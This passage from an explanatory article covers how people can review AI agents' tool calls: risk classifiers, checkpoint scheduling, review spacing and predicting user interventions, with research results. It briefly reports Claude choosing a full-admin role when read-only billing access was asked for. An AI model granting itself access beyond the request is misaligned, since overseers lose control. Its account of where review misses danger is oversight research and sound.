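If a wrong deletion would set work back by 100 hours and the reviewer catches 95% of wrong deletions, a 20-second review saves more time on average than it takes whenever the chance of a wrong deletion is above about 1 in 17,000. Far more actions would pass that test than one person could review, so the reviewer should start with the most valuable reviews and stop when time or attention runs out.

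Ou writes on a personal blog that the dominant approach is to sort tool calls by risk and have people review only the few dangerous ones. Claude Code's auto mode automates this approach. Its classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, and the agent then tries another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. An Anthropic employee once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch, which a rule based only on irreversibility might have missed.

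This approach takes up much less of a person's attention. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Risk estimates are open to dispute, however. Turan had a language model rate the 125 actions as a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic reviewer and a strict compliance officer. The three sets of ratings agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 actions safe, while the cautious one rated 45 safe. A company therefore has to choose how much risk it will accept as well as which classifier to use.

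Selecting by uncertainty means sending an action to review when the next-action forecast is spread over several possibilities. A common measure of this spread is entropy, the average log loss that a forecaster should expect if the forecast is accurate:

entropy = −(p_1 ln p_1 + p_2 ln p_2 + ...)

A reviewer who ranked forecasts by entropy alone would check some harmless choices before a likely deletion. An even split between listing volumes and reading a file has an entropy of 0.69 nats, while a forecast of 90% for deletion and 10% for listing has an entropy of only 0.33 nats. Uncertainty is more useful when the possible actions differ greatly in harm, because the reviewer's answer could then change the outcome.

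### Checkpoints that minimize completion time

Checkpoints let a person review several actions at once. To find out how people do this, Zhou, Roy and colleagues watched eight people use agents for tasks such as planning a trip and editing images (*When Should Users Check?*, 2026). The participants usually checked the final result, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest.

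Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that places checkpoints so as to minimize the expected time to finish the task correctly. Suppose the user has confirmed that everything up to step i is right. If the next check comes after step j, the expected time to the end is

T(i, j) = time to check + P(no error by j) × V(j) + the sum, over each step m from i + 1 to j, of P(first error at m) × [time to find, fix and redo + V(m − 1)]

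V(j) is the lowest expected time from a confirmed step j to the end. The software works backwards from the last step, calculating the best next checkpoint from each earlier step.

An eight-step shopping task shows the trade-off in adding a check. Suppose each step takes the agent 20 seconds and it makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent does all eight steps and then redoes seven, which takes 300 seconds. With an extra check after step 4, it does four steps, redoes three and then does the last four, which takes 220 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 8, the extra check only adds time.

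The researchers tested the model with 48 people and simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played the cooking game *Overcooked*. Most trials contained one planned error. The model's checkpoints reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds when participants checked only at the end to 228.9 seconds. The time saved depended on where the error occurred.

| Position of the error | Change in completion time |
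|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks. Each check took 38% less time on average, because people only had to consider the latest steps.

The experiment shows that some intermediate checks helped, but not that the model chose the best places for them, because it did not compare the model's checkpoints with evenly spaced ones or with a check after every step. The agents were also deliberately unreliable, and more reliable ones would need fewer checks. At 87.5% accuracy per step, the shopping agent would complete all eight steps correctly only about 34% of the time.

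A reviewer who oversees many agents might also gain less than 13.54%. Executing the steps took 78% of the completion time, and such a reviewer could spend that time on other agents. The checks require the reviewer's attention, and the new schedule increased the total time people spent on them.

The model measures losses only in time and assumes that the agent can redo any mistaken step, so it would give no special protection to the only copy of a company's accounts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include other kinds of loss and require a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

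### Spacing reviews unevenly

A person who can review a long job only three times has to choose when to do so. Luo and Ding (2026) prove in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* that, under certain assumptions, the gaps between reviews should stay the same or grow as the work proceeds.

In one model, an agent builds something in stages, such as a report, without fully knowing what the user wants. Each review realigns the agent with the user's goal, but its expected error then grows with every stage until the next review. A review also corrects a fixed share of the errors in the work added since the previous one. Later reviews take more work because the person has to inspect everything produced so far.

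Swapping two gaps shows why this result holds. Suppose the user reviews the work after stages 5 and 7, so the gaps are five stages and two. Moving the earlier review to stage 2 reverses them to two and five. The expected error stays the same, because it depends only on the lengths of the gaps. But if the effort each review takes is proportional to the amount of work so far, the total effort falls from 5 + 7 = 12 units to 2 + 7 = 9. The same swap improves any schedule with a longer gap before a shorter one. The best gaps are nearly equal if reviews take no effort, but if the effort rises steeply enough as the work accumulates, all the reviews should come at the very beginning.

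Luo and Ding tested six schedules on two ten-stage tasks: writing the related-work section of a research paper and building a web page. The table gives quality scores out of 10, averaged over 40 papers and 10 web pages.

| Reviews after stages | Related-work section | Web page |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 7.56 |
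| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 6.58 |

Every review schedule did better than no review. On the related-work sections, the differences between the schedules were small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. On the web pages, reviewing after stages 1, 3 and 6 gave the highest average score.

The experiments are a weak test of the principle because only one of the five schedules with reviews, the late one, violates it. The other four, including the nearly even one (2, 5, 8), have gaps that never shrink. Language models also acted as the reviewer and the judge, so the results do not show how people's effort or attention would change.

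The principle may not hold for an agent's actions. A person reviewing a report may have to reread earlier pages, but someone checking an agent's log may need only the entries since the last check, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. If later reviews take no more effort than earlier ones, the argument for longer gaps fails. The principle also depends on errors mattering equally at every stage. If the storage agent makes its only deletion near the end, a schedule with growing gaps might leave the most dangerous part of the run with the least review.

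### Predicting when a user will step in

Software could also learn from a user's past behaviour and ask for input when that user would probably intervene. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected a dataset for this purpose, CowCorpus, in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. It contains 400 web sessions in which 20 people worked with an agent. Each person did ten standard tasks and ten of their own choice, and could pause the agent or take over at any time.

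People intervened to correct mistakes, to express preferences they had not mentioned, and to help the agent with difficult web pages. The researchers measured how often each person intervened, how much of the work they did, when they stepped in, and whether they returned control. They then sorted the users into four groups:

- Hands-off users rarely intervened.
- Hands-on users intervened often and took many steps themselves.
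- Collaborative users stepped in selectively, usually earlier in the task, and returned control to the agent.
- Takeover users seldom stepped in, but when they did, it was usually late and they tended to finish the task themselves.

Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict whether the user would intervene, given the trace, the current web page and the pending action. Their timing score runs from 0 to 1. It rewards predicting the exact step of an intervention and penalizes false alarms more the further they are from that step.

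| Predictor | Correct steps | Timing score |
|---|---|---|
| Never predicts an intervention | 85.3% | 0 |
| Always predicts an intervention | 14.7% | 0.151 |
| GPT-4o | 74.1% | 0.147 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 68.1% | 0.293 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on CowCorpus | 85.3% | 0.303 |

The trained Gemma model had the best timing score, only slightly ahead of Claude, which had no such training. Gemma was right on no more steps than a predictor that always predicted no intervention. The test set had only 251 steps, about 37 of them with interventions, so small differences between models may not be reliable.

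The researchers then built predictors into a working agent, which asked for input only when it expected the user to intervene. Sixteen people used it, including four from the original group, and their average ratings were 36.8% higher than earlier ratings of the agent without a predictor. The researchers did not randomize the order of the two versions, so the gain could partly reflect who took part or what they expected. The ratings covered things like effort, control and speed, but not whether the agent did less harm.

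The model predicts the person's behaviour, not the agent's. This is more useful for preferences, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, where the user is the authority, than for safety, where a perfect predictor of someone's interventions would predict none when that person overlooks a danger. If Guo and colleagues' method were trained on Anthropic's testers, it would predict that they accept the dangerous command most of the time. Guo and colleagues left hands-off users out of training because those users provided no interventions to learn from, but an agent working for them can still delete the wrong volume.

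### Dividing up a reviewer's time

A company could combine several of these rules. With ten storage agents and 3,600 actions an hour, a person might review all 29 or so irreversible calls, the 71 other actions with the highest estimated risk, and 20 more chosen at random. These 120 reviews an hour would take up two thirds of the reviewer's time, and the average wait would be 20 seconds.

The reviewer has enough time for this schedule but may not stay attentive, since Anthropic's testers caught very little after 50 prompts. The company could measure the reviewer's attention by occasionally showing them a dangerous request that the software will never carry out, as in Anthropic's experiment. If the reviewer starts to miss these requests, the company could add a second reviewer or send fewer routine actions.

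Within a week, the random reviews can reveal a common problem that the selection rules miss, but they can't rule out a rare one. At 20 an hour, they add up to 800 in a 40-hour week. If none of the 800 actions were harmful, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.4% of the remaining actions were harmful, assuming that the reviewer would have recognized the harm. But with almost 3,500 such actions an hour, 0.4% would still be about 14 harmful actions every hour.
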